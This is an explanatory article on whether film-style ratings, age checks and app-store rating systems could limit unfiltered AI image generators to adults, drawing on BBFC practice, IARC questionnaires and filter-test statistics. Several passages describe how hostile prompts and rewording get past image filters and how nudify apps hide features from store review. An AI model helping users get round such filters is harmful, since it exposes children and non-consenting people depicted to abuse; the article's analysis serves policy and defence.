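# Age checks and film-style ratings as a model for limiting unfiltered AI image generators to adults

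## What an unfiltered image generator is and what limiting it to adults would mean

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures from a written request or an uploaded photo. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's generators alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The big commercial generators have filters that stop them from producing certain pictures, and sexual pictures are among the first things those filters block. An unfiltered generator has no such controls and will attempt whatever the user asks for, including illegal pictures.

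Most countries already restrict some pictures to adults. A recognised body rates films, while shops and websites check customers' ages, and the law bans a small class of material outright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made that comparison in October 2025, after announcing that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for verified adults. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes his post, which said that society already draws such boundaries and gave "R-rated movies" as the example. The example is slightly inaccurate, since an American R rating admits under-17s with a parent, while NC-17 excludes them. Whether the comparison suits image generators depends on how they work and on what people mean by "unfiltered".

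### From request to picture

A typical image generator has two main parts. A text encoder turns the request into a long list of numbers that represent its meaning. A second network starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using those numbers to guide each step towards a picture that fits the words. In the art project *World Simulator*, Cole and Grierson (2026) showed this process by stopping a video model early. One or two steps produced a suggestive haze, and three to five produced recognisable objects. Chatbots often add a stage before image generation. In the system that OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes, a language model expands a vague request into a detailed one before the image model receives it.

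A developer can put a filter in three places, and the earliest is the training data. A generator learns from captioned pictures, so the developer can take out the sexual ones before training starts. *MONET* (2026), a large public collection of such pictures, excluded any image flagged by at least one of several nudity detectors, accepting some wrongful removals in order to miss fewer images with nudity. Together with an earlier round of filtering, this removed about 2.5 million images and left 118.6 million.

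Removing unsafe images from the training data reduces unsafe output but does not eliminate it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator repeatedly on collections with different shares of unsafe images, then gave each version 10,000 prompts, most of them meant to provoke unsafe output. When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, so were 26.4% of the results. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the results were still unsafe, and this fell only to 13.6% when the researchers discarded every training image flagged by any of four classifiers. "Unsafe" here covers violence, hate and weapons as well as sex, so these are not pornography rates. The researchers suspect that the model can combine harmless things it has learned into an unsafe picture unlike anything in its training data. With ordinary prompts, every version produced about 1% unsafe images,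 so cleaning the data mattered only when users tried to get unsafe output.

A training-data filter also affects everyone who uses the model, adult or child. Unless a company runs two separate models, it has to put an adults-only setting in one of the other two places.

One of those is the request. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes the common design, in which software converts the request into numbers, measures their distance from each entry on a list of banned concepts, and discards the request if any distance falls below a threshold. Cruder versions only look for forbidden words, while newer ones use a language model to check the whole request.

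A classifier can also inspect the finished image before the user gets it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for both filters. Prompts written to break the company's rules yielded 3,112 images, of which 685 did break them. The image filter alone would have caught 87.3% of the 685, and the request filter alone 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%, leaving 27 images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the next version, breaks the results down by subject. Hostile prompts on sexual themes were blocked 89.1% of the time, produced a harmless image 10.4% of the time, and got a forbidden image through about 0.5% of the time.

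### Unfiltered and adult-permitting generators

An image generator with an "adult mode" allows sexual pictures but still blocks illegal ones, such as sexual images of children or of real people without consent, while an unfiltered or "uncensored" generator allows the illegal ones too. People use "adult mode" and "uncensored" interchangeably despite this difference.

A request for adult content can easily become a request for an unfiltered generator. In *Request for 18+ Image Generation Mode with Age Verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a paying subscriber asks for a way for adults to make adult content "in a controlled and responsible way". A few lines later, the subscriber asks that verified users be able to unlock a "no restrictions" mode. The subscriber probably had nothing illegal in mind, but such a mode, taken literally, is an unfiltered generator, which could also make images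 that are illegal regardless of the user's age.

Altman said ChatGPT would still not allow content that harms others, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a project on image filters that can follow different policies for different settings, gives an idea of how a service might do this. Its sample policy for social media blocks exposed genitals and sex toys but allows nudity in classical art, and a service for adults could loosen rules like those. Sexualised images of minors fall under an absolute block.

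A generator that allows adult content needs better filters than one that bans it. A company that bans all nudity can get by with a crude nudity detector, but one that allows it has to distinguish adults from minors and invented faces from real ones. Consent is even harder to check, because nothing in a picture shows whether the real person it depicts agreed to it.

Civitai, an American platform for AI-generated art, allowed mature content from its launch, and abuse followed. According to O'Brien, the company introduced measures against sexual images of children in 2024 but remained a hub for AI pornography, including fake images of celebrities. In 2025, under pressure from card processors and a new federal law, it blocked deepfakes of real people, and engagement dropped. A blanket block like this means the company doesn't have to judge whether the people shown consented.

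### Hosted services and downloadable models

A hosted service runs on a company's computers, and users reach it through a website or app. Because the company holds the accounts, receives every request and produces every picture, it can ask for proof of age, apply its filters and close accounts. It can also report crimes. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, for example, describes continuing work to detect, block and report abuse material.

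A downloadable model is a set of files that anyone can copy and run at home. Once the files are on a user's own machine, the model's maker has no account to check and can't see what the user requests. The maker could ask for a birth date on the download page, but that would check only the person who downloaded the files, who could then share them with others.

Filters on downloadable generators can also work poorly. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the downloadable Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose protection was an add-on checker for finished images. The checker blocked 16.5% of harmful sexual requests, while four hosted set-ups in the same test, two of them versions of DALL·E 3, blocked at least 98.5%.

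A downloadable model is not necessarily unfiltered, because its files still lack whatever the developer left out of the training data. Cole and Grierson chose a downloadable video model because commercial services would have rejected their material, scenes from a 1971 gay erotic film. The model turned the scenes into kitchen appliances and odd architecture, which they attributed to a lack of such images in its training data. This protection can weaken, however. Friedrich and colleagues found that further training on entirely harmless photographs raised the unsafe share of their cleanest model's output by 8.7 percentage points. They also found that the unsafe share rose by about six points a year across 17 downloadable models released since October 2022.

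### Rating, checking and banning

The rules for adult films and pornography do three separate jobs, and each protects somebody different.

Film classification examiners watch a film and state the ages it suits, which protects viewers from an unwelcome surprise and helps parents choose. A rating alone doesn't stop anyone from watching. To do that, a shop, cinema or website must check customers' ages and turn away anyone too young, which protects children who want to get in. Some material may not be supplied to anyone, even adults. A classification body can ban a film by refusing to classify it, and criminal law can ban material directly. Bans often protect people who are not customers, above all the person depicted.

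Film-style rating is hard to apply to image generators because a generated picture doesn't exist until somebody asks for it, so examiners can't rate it in advance as they would a film. At three billion images a week, or about 5,000 a second, no panel could look at them all. A scheme therefore has to either rate the generator as a product or have software judge the images, roughly as a finished-image filter already does.

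Checking customers' ages is easier to apply to image generators, at least to hosted services. Age assurance is the general term for any method of finding out whether a user is old enough. Age verification relies on a record, such as an identity document or a bank's data, while age estimation infers age from something else, such as a face or the use of an email address. Estimation spares most people from providing documents but makes mistakes near the legal age, so operators often set a higher challenge age. If the legal age is 18 and the challenge age is 25, someone the software estimates to be 22 must pass a second check, while someone it estimates to be 40 gets in without one. British law already requires pornography sites to use age assurance, and regulators have begun to press nudify services, generators that turn photos of clothed people into fake nudes, to do the same.

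ChatGPT combines several methods of checking age. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), it estimates a user's age from signals such as the topics they discuss, when they use it and how long they have had the account. Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can appeal with a live selfie or an identity document. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) put the error rate of the estimates above 10%, but that figure does not distinguish adults mistaken for children from children mistaken for adults. The second error is more serious because it defeats the purpose of the check, whereas an adult can correct the first by giving up a few minutes and some privacy.

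### The case for an adults-only gate

The legal argument for age checks is that in many countries adults may make and look at sexual pictures, so a filter that blocks them for every user holds adults to a rule meant for children.

Blanket filters also block many requests that aren't for pornography. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 prompts on five generators, which blocked about a quarter of the attempts in some way. All five rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even one for museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Four rejected a prompt for a breastfeeding baby. Cheng and colleagues wrote harmless prompts that sounded sexual, and the four hosted set-ups blocked between 34% and 68% of them.

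Those generators are old now, and filters have improved, but tightening a filter still blocks more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports that when the company added refusals by the chatbot to its existing blocks, the share of safe results rose from 95.5% to 97.1%, while the share of permitted requests that were fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. OpenAI's own rules determine which requests count as permitted, so the second measure excludes requests for lawful erotica that those rules forbid.

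For some artists, content filters are more than a nuisance. The study *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) followed a small group of queer artists in the United States through five weeks of workshops with GPT-4 and DALL·E 3. Several ran into blocks on bodies, sex and homoerotic work. One said that if you shut out the erotic, "you also block off a huge portion of existence".

Riccio and colleagues point out that users can turn off SafeSearch, the filter in Google's image search. An image generator could offer the same switch behind an age check. Children would still get the filtered version, adults would lose only the time the check takes, and illegal pictures would stay blocked for everyone. Altman argued for this on the grounds of adult freedom, but Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had postponed its adult mode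 several times and had no launch date for it.

Justin Maier, Civitai's chief executive, also argued that training on mature pictures made models better at human anatomy in general. There is little evidence on this. Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from filtering, but they used general measures of image quality and trained mostly on images that other generators had made, so they could have missed a decline in anatomy.

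Critics doubt that age checks would keep minors out. The businessman Mark Cuban, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, could not see how OpenAI would "age gate successfully enough", and an error rate above 10% supports his doubt. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, rejected the film comparison as "not really useful" in remarks that the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics republished in *ChatGPT Will Soon Allow Adults to Generate Erotica*. She worried that people would grow dependent on chatbot relationships, a concern that applies less to a tool that only makes pictures.

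An exchange on Adobe's user forum is a bigger problem for the proposal. In *Explicit Images in Firefly* (Friendly_Walrus98A2, 2023), a user who wanted risqué symbolism for fine-art sketches suggested that Adobe offer verified adults a premium tier of its generator. A volunteer replied that Firefly's users already had to be 18. Its terms excluded children, at least on paper, but still banned explicit nudity. Keeping children out was evidently not the only reason for the ban. A company with other reasons, such as its card processor or its reputation, may keep its filter however good the age check gets.

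The bigger gap is that age checks don't protect the person depicted. A 40-year-old can pass a perfectly working check and then ask for a nude picture of a colleague. So even at full strength, the argument for an age gate supports a generator that allows adult content, but not an unfiltered one.

Age-limit schemes can be compared by what they rate (the picture, the tool or nothing), whom they check and when (at purchase, sign-up, download or each request), and whom they protect or leave out. Under the forum subscriber's proposal, nobody rates anything, and OpenAI checks the account holder, presumably once, when he or she opts in. That protects children who would otherwise find the adult setting on their own accounts, but it doesn't protect the colleague in the picture or any child with a downloadable model at home.

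## British film and video classification, from submission to the licensed sex shop

Britain controls pornography on disc with ratings, age checks and bans. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), an independent body that the film industry set up in 1912, rates each video. Shops with a council licence sell the explicit ones to adults, and nobody may sell a video that the BBFC has refused to rate. Most people now watch pornography online, where publishers don't have to submit anything for rating. British governments have twice tried to apply parts of the disc system to websites.

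### The Video Recordings Act

Video recorders went on sale in Britain in 1978, when no law governed what companies could release on tape or to whom. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, the big distributors held back at first because they feared for their cinema takings. That left the market to small firms, which could mostly afford only low-budget films, including horror and pornography. Newspapers called the most notorious tapes "video nasties".

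Prosecutors could use obscenity law against a tape once it was on sale, but this worked badly. Gough Square Chambers (2015), a set of barristers, notes that several prosecutions failed because nobody could be sure in advance that a tape was legally obscene, and that the attention gave the tapes free publicity.

The *Video Recordings Act 1984* required videos to be classified before they were sold. Section 9 makes it an offence to supply or offer to supply a video that has no certificate, so a prosecutor no longer has to persuade a jury that the film is obscene. Section 10 covers anyone who holds such a video in order to supply it. Other sections cover selling a video in breach of its rating, selling the most explicit category outside a licensed sex shop, and false or missing labels.

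The Act is aimed at trade, so although "supply" includes gifts and loans, a supply is exempt if it is neither for reward nor part of a business. Lending a tape to a friend is therefore legal. Most educational videos and most videos about sport, religion or music don't need a certificate either, unless they show more than mild sexual activity.

Prosecutors used section 9 successfully for over twenty years. In 2009, the government announced that the Act was unenforceable against individuals because nobody had notified the European Commission of the offences, which European rules required. Parliament fixed this with a short law that repealed and immediately revived the relevant sections. The new law took effect on 21 January 2010, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recorded.

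### One explicit video, step by step

The distributor of a DVD that shows real, consensual sex between adults sends the finished work to the BBFC and pays a fee that depends largely on its running time. Under the Act, this delivery is an exempted supply, because otherwise a distributor could break the law by asking for a certificate.

BBFC examiners, called Compliance Officers, watch the work and check it against the criminal law and published guidelines, which the BBFC updates every four or five years. The Act requires them to have "special regard" to the likelihood that people will watch the video at home, where a child may see it, so the BBFC intervenes more often with videos than with cinema films. Difficult decisions can go to the Statutory Classifiers, who are the chief executive, president and vice-presidents. The BBFC's *Statutory Classifiers Minutes* have been public since 2016.

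The officers first decide whether the work is pornography, which the BBFC's *18 – Suitable only for adults* defines as content "designed primarily for the purpose of sexual arousal". Pornography in which the sex may be simulated generally gets an 18, and an ordinary shop can sell it to any adult. Clear images of real sex, strong fetish material and sexually explicit animation go into a stricter category, R18. The DVD in this example would be an R18. Because the category includes animation, a work can be an R18 even if no real person performed in it.

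Some content is unacceptable in either category. The BBFC's *Online safety* names strangulation, non-consensual activity and scenes in which adults role-play as children. If the DVD has one such scene, the BBFC can require the distributor to cut it before issuing a certificate. If the problem runs through the whole work, or the distributor won't make the cuts, the BBFC can refuse a certificate. Section 9 then makes it illegal to sell the DVD, even to adults. Australian law has a formal category for the same outcome, Refused Classification.

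A refusal isn't always final. In 2011 the BBFC refused the horror film *The Human Centipede II*, then passed it at 18 a few months later after the distributor cut about two and a half minutes. Under the Act, possessing a refused video is an offence only if the owner means to supply it, although other laws can make the content illegal to possess.

An R18 certificate doesn't allow the distributor to sell the DVD in a supermarket. Hillingdon Council's *Classification Template*, which uses an older version of the BBFC's wording, restricts R18 works to specially licensed cinemas and licensed sex shops, and rules out mail order. In 2005 the High Court upheld the ban on mail order, partly because selling over the counter lets staff check the buyer's age. The shop has a strong reason to check, because the council that licenses it can revoke the licence.

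### The volume of work

The BBFC classified 1,315 feature films for cinemas in 2025, the most in its history, and rated 4% of cinema films 18. It also received 4,373 DVD and Blu-ray submissions, about 84 a week, and 40% of the submissions were anime. The disc trade has been shrinking. The BBFC's *110 years of classifying content* gives a figure of 5,527 video submissions for 2022.

Streaming services fall outside the 1984 Act, which covers discs, tapes and other storage devices, so the BBFC works with them by agreement. Netflix rates its own catalogue under the BBFC's guidelines. Prime Video moved to a similar arrangement in July 2025 after a year's trial, and the BBFC audits Prime Video's decisions and trains its staff. For the British launch of HBO Max, in March 2026, the BBFC used an AI tool to mark violence, nudity and bad language for its officers, who then chose the ratings. They finished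 the catalogue in six months. The BBFC estimates that without the tool the job would have taken one person 1,570 working days, or about seven years.

American film ratings have always been voluntary. The Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, has run them since 1968, and no law requires distributors to submit their films. A distributor who dislikes an NC-17 rating can reject it and release the film unrated. Cinemas turn children away under their own policies, and courts have struck down attempts to give the ratings legal force. The system lasts because the studios agreed to use it and many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films. It rarely covers pornography, whose producers label their own work "XXX". When Altman compared erotica in ChatGPT to R-rated movies, he was therefore comparing it to a voluntary system that largely leaves out pornography.

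### The plan for age checks, 2017 to 2019

The Digital Economy Act 2017, the first attempt to take the British system online, required commercial pornography sites to check that their visitors were adults. In February 2018 the government designated the BBFC as the regulator. The BBFC had rated pornography for decades, but under this plan it would mainly have checked how sites kept children out, which it had not done before. It wrote a standard for age verification and later stated that it had "all systems in place" to make sites comply or face swift action.

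The plan left out most social media, because regulations exempted any site where less than a third of the content was pornographic, provided that it didn't market itself as a pornography site. In June 2019 the government again postponed the start date, because officials had failed to notify the European Commission of part of the scheme, much the same mistake that had undone the Video Recordings Act.

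In October 2019 Nicky Morgan, the culture secretary, dropped the plan (Robertson, 2019, *The UK porn block is finally dead*). The government said it would pursue age checks through a wider law on online harms. That law became the Online Safety Act 2023, which made Ofcom, the communications regulator, responsible for them. The BBFC's standard never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well its system would have worked.

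The one-third rule would have been very hard to apply to an image generator. A regulator can sample a website's existing pages, but the pornographic share of a generator's output changes with what its users request. An assistant used mainly for office work might fall far below one-third and still produce more sexual images than a specialist site.

### The Bertin review and the new offences

The second attempt concerns what the pornography shows. In February 2025 the government published *The Challenge of Regulating Online Pornography*, an independent review by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer. She found "a total absence of government scrutiny of the sector", laws that were "mostly ineffective and rarely enforced", and police who gave the subject low priority.

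Bertin's main argument is that the offline rules for pornography should also apply online. A distributor who sells a DVD of a scene the BBFC would refuse commits an offence, while a website could show many of the same scenes to millions of people without breaking any law. Her report discusses a code of practice, an accreditation scheme and content audits. In the proposed audits, a body such as the BBFC would inspect what pornography platforms host and check that they are dealing with illegal and prohibited content. Platforms would not have to submit each video before publishing it, which would be unworkable at their scale. Bertin also argued in the Lords that sites should have to verify the age and consent of everyone who appears on them.

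The BBFC would like the auditing job, and it commissioned a survey that supports creating it. Revealing Reality's *BBFC Pornography Survey Report* (2025) covers about 2,000 adults in Britain who use online pornography. One in three had come across violent or abusive content in the previous three months, and 58% were concerned about how much of it there was, according to the BBFC's *1 in 3 adult pornography users exposed to violent or abusive content*. Four in five backed new laws to bring online pornography into line with the offline rules. That support is striking because people who use pornography might be expected to resist such laws, though it is easier to support a ban on "violent or abusive" content in general than to agree on which scenes it should cover.

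The government has acted mostly through criminal law. In December 2025 a minister told the Lords that new offences on pornography showing strangulation would become priority offences under the Online Safety Act, which obliges platforms to take steps against the material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). In April 2026 government amendments added pornography depicting incest and pornography in which adults role-play as children (*New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography*). Bertin told the Lords that the changes marked "the beginning of a new era" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April 2026 (ECP Safeguarding, *Legislation*, 2026).

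The offences came into force in England and Wales on 6 November 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) sets out maximum sentences of five years for publishing any of this material, three years for possessing the role-play kind and two years for possessing the others. People have a defence if they received an image without asking for it and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time.

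These offences bring part of the BBFC's list of unacceptable content into the criminal law. They are stricter than the disc system in one respect, since they cover a private person who keeps a picture as well as a business that sells one. But they don't create an online equivalent of the certificate, and pornography sites still don't have to submit their videos to a classifier. For that, Bertin is waiting on a government plan for "parity" between the online and offline rules. Parallel Parliament's *Pornography* (2026) reproduces a written answer in which Baroness Twycross, a government whip, confirmed that a team from four departments would publish the plan within six months of the bill becoming law, which made it due by 29 October 2026. It also records that another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the plan would test audit and reporting functions and consider how they fit with the work of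 the BBFC and Ofcom.

### Applying the system to an image generator

The disc system depends above all on the work staying the same after classification. An officer can watch a DVD once, and every copy sold afterwards will contain the same scenes, with any cuts still in place. The maker of an image generator has no finished work to submit, and the nearest thing to a cut is a filter, which the company can loosen overnight. A certificate for one version would mean little after an update.

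The 1984 Act wouldn't cover still images in any case, however explicit, because it applies only to a "video work", which has to be a moving picture. It probably wouldn't cover video generators either. The Act defines a video recording as a disc or other storage device with information from which a video work "may be produced", which arguably describes a memory stick with a video generator on it. But the BBFC has to give each work it certifies a unique title, and nobody can list the videos a generator might make.

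The arrangement with Netflix looks more promising. A company could use software to rate its own generator's pictures, and an outside body could audit a sample of the ratings. The auditor of a streaming service can watch the same episode the company rated, but a generator may return a different picture each time someone repeats a request. The auditor would therefore need either a large set of test requests or access to pictures that customers had made. Test requests show only how the generator handles what the auditor thought to ask for. Customers' pictures are better evidence, but many would be private sexual fantasies, and customers might reasonably object to an inspector looking through them.

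The system also needs a publisher whom the authorities can find. A DVD distributor comes forward because it can't legally sell anything otherwise, and it has stock and income to lose. The company behind a hosted generator is in a similar position if it has staff or customers' payments in Britain. Users are much harder to regulate this way. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and sends it to three friends for free is neither trading nor earning a reward, and the 1984 Act exempts that kind of supply even for videos. Parliament wrote the Act to control a trade, but much of the harm from generators comes from people who aren't selling anything.

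Sex shop licensing transfers fairly well to hosted services. A regulator could license generators that allow adult content, require them to check ages at sign-up, and withdraw the licence if they let children in. Operators, like shop owners, would have a reason to comply because they could lose their business. But a sex shop sells only stock that the BBFC has already passed, so its staff have to judge only the customer. A licensed generator would also have to judge each picture within seconds. Licensing also works only if customers need a licensed seller, and people who can run a downloadable model at home don't need one.

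Bans that apply even to adults carry over best to image generators, because they don't depend on anyone submitting a work for classification. The November 2026 offences cover pornography in which the people appear real to a reasonable person. That test is about how a picture looks, so on its face it covers a photorealistic generated image as well as a photograph, but not an obvious cartoon. It also covers a picture made at home and never shown to anyone.

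It is hard to know in advance what the ban covers. The opinion piece *Labour must not be the Mary Whitehouse party* (Soft Power, 2026) argues that the government "has mistaken prohibition for protection" and cites a sex worker's worry that the new law is too vague. The Ministry of Justice's guidance gives "strangulation" its ordinary meaning and leaves the court to decide what counts in each case. A DVD distributor unsure about a scene can submit it to the BBFC, which will say what must be cut before the DVD goes on sale. Someone using an image generator has nobody to ask, and if their request is borderline, they may be in possession of an illegal image as soon as it appears on the screen.

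## Ratings for games and apps whose content is not fixed

The BBFC can rate a disc because every copy contains the same scenes. Many video games have no fixed content but still carry age ratings. Players of Fortnite, for example, build their own "islands" and publish them for others to play, so no examiner could see the whole game in advance. Under the rules in Epic Games' *Creative Islands*, anyone who builds a new island must complete an age-rating questionnaire before Fortnite's moderators review the island.

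Rating by questionnaire is the best reply to the objection that nobody can rate an image generator because its pictures don't exist yet. The questionnaire comes from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a joint system of games-rating bodies from several countries. According to IARC, more than 3 million developers have used it to rate over 19 million games and apps for free. By comparison, the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) handles only a few thousand discs a year.

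### How IARC works

To publish an app on a participating store such as Google Play, a developer first answers one set of questions about the app's content and interactive features. PEGI, the European games-rating body, explains that the questions combine the criteria of all the participating rating bodies. Software immediately turns the answers into a rating for each region, without an examiner having to review the app first. The same answers can therefore produce different age ratings in Germany and the United States.

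ESRB, the American ratings body, lists three parts to each rating: an age category, content descriptors and interactive elements. The descriptors name the kind of content in the app. According to IARC, the interactive elements show whether users can buy things, talk to other users, share their location or reach the internet. None of these labels would show a parent that an app makes pictures on request, but IARC could easily add one.

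The store then displays the local rating, and the developer can reuse the certificate on other IARC stores. After release, ESRB tests products and corrects wrong ratings, while USK, the German body, checks ratings regularly and may also review one after a complaint. IARC sends corrections to the stores electronically.

IARC trusts the developer's answers first and checks them afterwards, the reverse of the BBFC's order. This works well enough for a Fortnite island, because its builder knows whether it contains blood. The developer of an image generator has to answer questions about images that users have not yet requested. An honest developer who is asked whether the app contains nudity might have to say that it does if a user requests it and the filter fails.

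### How Apple and Google rate image generators

Google Play takes its ratings from IARC. Apple has its own questionnaire and calculates a rating from the developer's answers. For sexual content, Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* gives these minimum ratings:

| What the developer declares | Apple's rating |
|---|---|
| Infrequent mature or suggestive themes | 9+ |
| Infrequent sexual content or nudity | 13+ |
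| Frequent mature or suggestive themes | 16+ |
| Frequent sexual content or nudity | 18+ |
| Any graphic sexual content or nudity | Unrated, and barred from the App Store |

This scale depends mostly on how often sensitive content appears, which a game's developer can judge by going through the game. With an image generator, that frequency depends on the users. 9to5Mac reported that Apple has told developers to count "AI assistants and chatbot functionality" when they estimate it. However, Apple's questionnaire has no item for generating images.

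In other cases, Apple rates apps by what they make possible. An app with unrestricted web access is rated at least 16+, whatever its users look at. Since 16 November 2026, developers have also had to declare any virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic exchanges, "whether scripted or generated", and an app with such a companion is rated at least 18+. Apple could likewise set a minimum age for apps that edit photos of people, so that developers would not have to predict how their apps will be used. Australian regulators take a similar approach when they ask what a service is "capable of being used" for.

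Neither store accepts apps for making pornography, even at 18+. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "overtly sexual or pornographic material". They make a narrow exception for incidental mature posts from a web service, which must stay hidden until the user turns them on through the service's website. Apps built around creators' work must let users identify content above the app's age rating and restrict access to it by verified or declared age. According to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), Apple added in June that developers are responsible for removing forbidden content and, if Apple finds any, must give it a plan for improvement.

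Google bans sexual content too, along with apps that claim to undress people. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers pictures and videos made from users' requests, and Google holds developers responsible for what their apps generate. A generator that allows adult content therefore has to reach customers some other way, usually through a website.

### Nudify apps with children's ratings

Apps of a kind that both Apple and Google ban from their stores have carried ratings for children. Early in 2026, Google Play rated the video app DreamFace 13+ and Apple rated it 9+, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. Testers had found that the app would make a clothed woman appear topless.

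For its April report, *Dangerous by Design*, the American campaign group Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores for terms linked to undressing and deepfakes. About 40% of the apps in the top results could show a woman nude or barely dressed, and the group counted 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. One of these, FaceTool, was rated for all ages on Google Play and put a clothed woman's face on a topless body without any warning. The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist.

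Google's spokesman replied, correctly, that IARC, not Google, sets the age ratings on Google Play. But IARC's software calculates them from the developer's answers, and the developer of a nudify app has an incentive to answer falsely because a low rating brings in more customers and attracts less suspicion.

Some developers raised their ratings after the group contacted them. One app went from 16+ to 18+, and another developer promised to move from "Everyone" to 18+. An 18+ rating was still wrong, because the stores' rules ban these apps whatever their age rating.

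For *Broken Promises* (2026), published in October, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google. One account in each pair had parental controls that limited him to apps rated for his age and required a parent's approval for every download. The four accounts could get 135 sexualized image apps. Even with the controls on, the Apple account downloaded 24 and the Google account 51, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026). EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the total includes apps that only put people in bikinis or lingerie. The parental controls relied on the apps' ratings, so they didn't block apps that were rated wrongly, and a parent approving a download would have seen the same wrong rating.

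Corrections also came too late for anyone who already had the app. When Apple and Google removed apps from their stores, the copies on the test phones kept working.

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools and revealed a deepfake generator after installation. A reviewer who opened one of these apps before approving it could have rated the innocent tool accurately without ever seeing the generator.

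Apple tightened its rules on 16 October (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*), three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Apple explained the new wording in a series of developer news items that begins with *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apps must now prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, and a separate rule covers developers who leave features out of the version they submit and add them after approval. Apple already prohibited both practices, so the effect will depend on how often it checks.

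### Rating a generator by its pictures

Instead of trusting developers' answers, examiners could test what their products make. They would write a set of requests, run each one several times, and sort the results into categories like the BBFC's. They would then need a rule for turning the results into a single rating.

Google already does part of this. In August 2026 its head of trust and safety for the Play store wrote that generative features are "less predictable" and that one check at submission isn't enough. Aquino (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, tells developers that Google tests apps repeatedly after they are published. Google wants reviewers to have access to every AI feature, including paid ones, and asks developers to keep records of their safety tests. Google uses its own tests to decide whether an app may stay in the store, but IARC still supplies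 the app's age rating.

Examiners would have to test the finished app as well as the model inside it. The Tech Transparency Project found that the app for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused to undress women in uploaded photos. Another developer's app, which used Grok to make its pictures, produced a topless image. The developer said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". He then tightened his app's settings, so a rating based on the first test would have been out of date.

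The rule for combining results matters just as much. Film examiners pay close attention to the worst moments, so one clear scene of real sex can put an otherwise tame pornographic film into R18. If examiners rated generators by their worst result, almost none would be rated suitable for children. Even OpenAI's two filters together let some forbidden pictures through in the company's hostile tests. A rule based on the typical result would be too lenient. Most people ask for harmless pictures most of the time, so even a generator with no filter could look suitable for a family.

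A compromise would be to set a maximum rate of prohibited pictures, but showing that a generator stays below a very low rate takes an enormous number of tests. Suppose examiners look at 3,000 images and find no prohibited ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because at any higher rate the examiners would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one prohibited image. When no prohibited images are found, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of images tested.

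A service that makes a million images a day could therefore pass this test and still produce up to 1,000 prohibited ones a day, though the real number might be much lower, or zero. To lower that upper bound to one a day, the examiners would need to test about 3 million images and find no failures. At OpenAI's 3 billion images a week, a service that passed the original test of 3,000 images could still produce up to roughly 430,000 prohibited ones a day.

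Even these figures assume that the examiners recognise every prohibited picture, and they would probably miss many fake nudes of real people.

They also assume that the test requests are like a random sample of the service's daily traffic. But a determined user, such as someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate, doesn't send typical requests. If the generator refuses, he can reword the request, try again and tell others what worked.

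Suppose a service makes a million images a day, 1% of them for people trying to get around its filters. If the filters fail on 5% of those, and everyone else's requests never produce a prohibited image, the service would make 500 prohibited images a day. Examiners who tested only ordinary requests would never find one. A random sample of 3,000 images from the service's actual output would be a better test, but it would still contain no prohibited ones about 22% of the time.

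Friedrich and colleagues' experiments show the same problem with real models. The generators they tested differed widely under hostile prompts but hardly at all under ordinary ones, so examiners who used only ordinary prompts would have rated the best and worst about the same.

A sensible rating would therefore need two sets of tests. Ordinary requests would show what a child might come across by accident, and hostile requests would show what a user could get by trying. The examiners should publish the two results separately, because an average would depend on how many hostile requests they included. The hostile result would go out of date faster, as users found new wording and companies changed their filters. It also wouldn't reflect one of a hosted service's better defences, closing the accounts of users who repeatedly make the same forbidden request.

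### Unfiltered and filtered generators

The examiners could rate an unfiltered generator after a few requests. It would make explicit pictures as soon as they asked, which is enough for R18 under the BBFC's categories or "Unrated" under Apple's. It would also attempt pictures that are illegal even for adults, so it belongs with the works that a classification body refuses to pass. Every unfiltered generator would get the same result, whether it draws blurry cartoons or makes convincing fake photographs of real people, although the second kind is far more dangerous.

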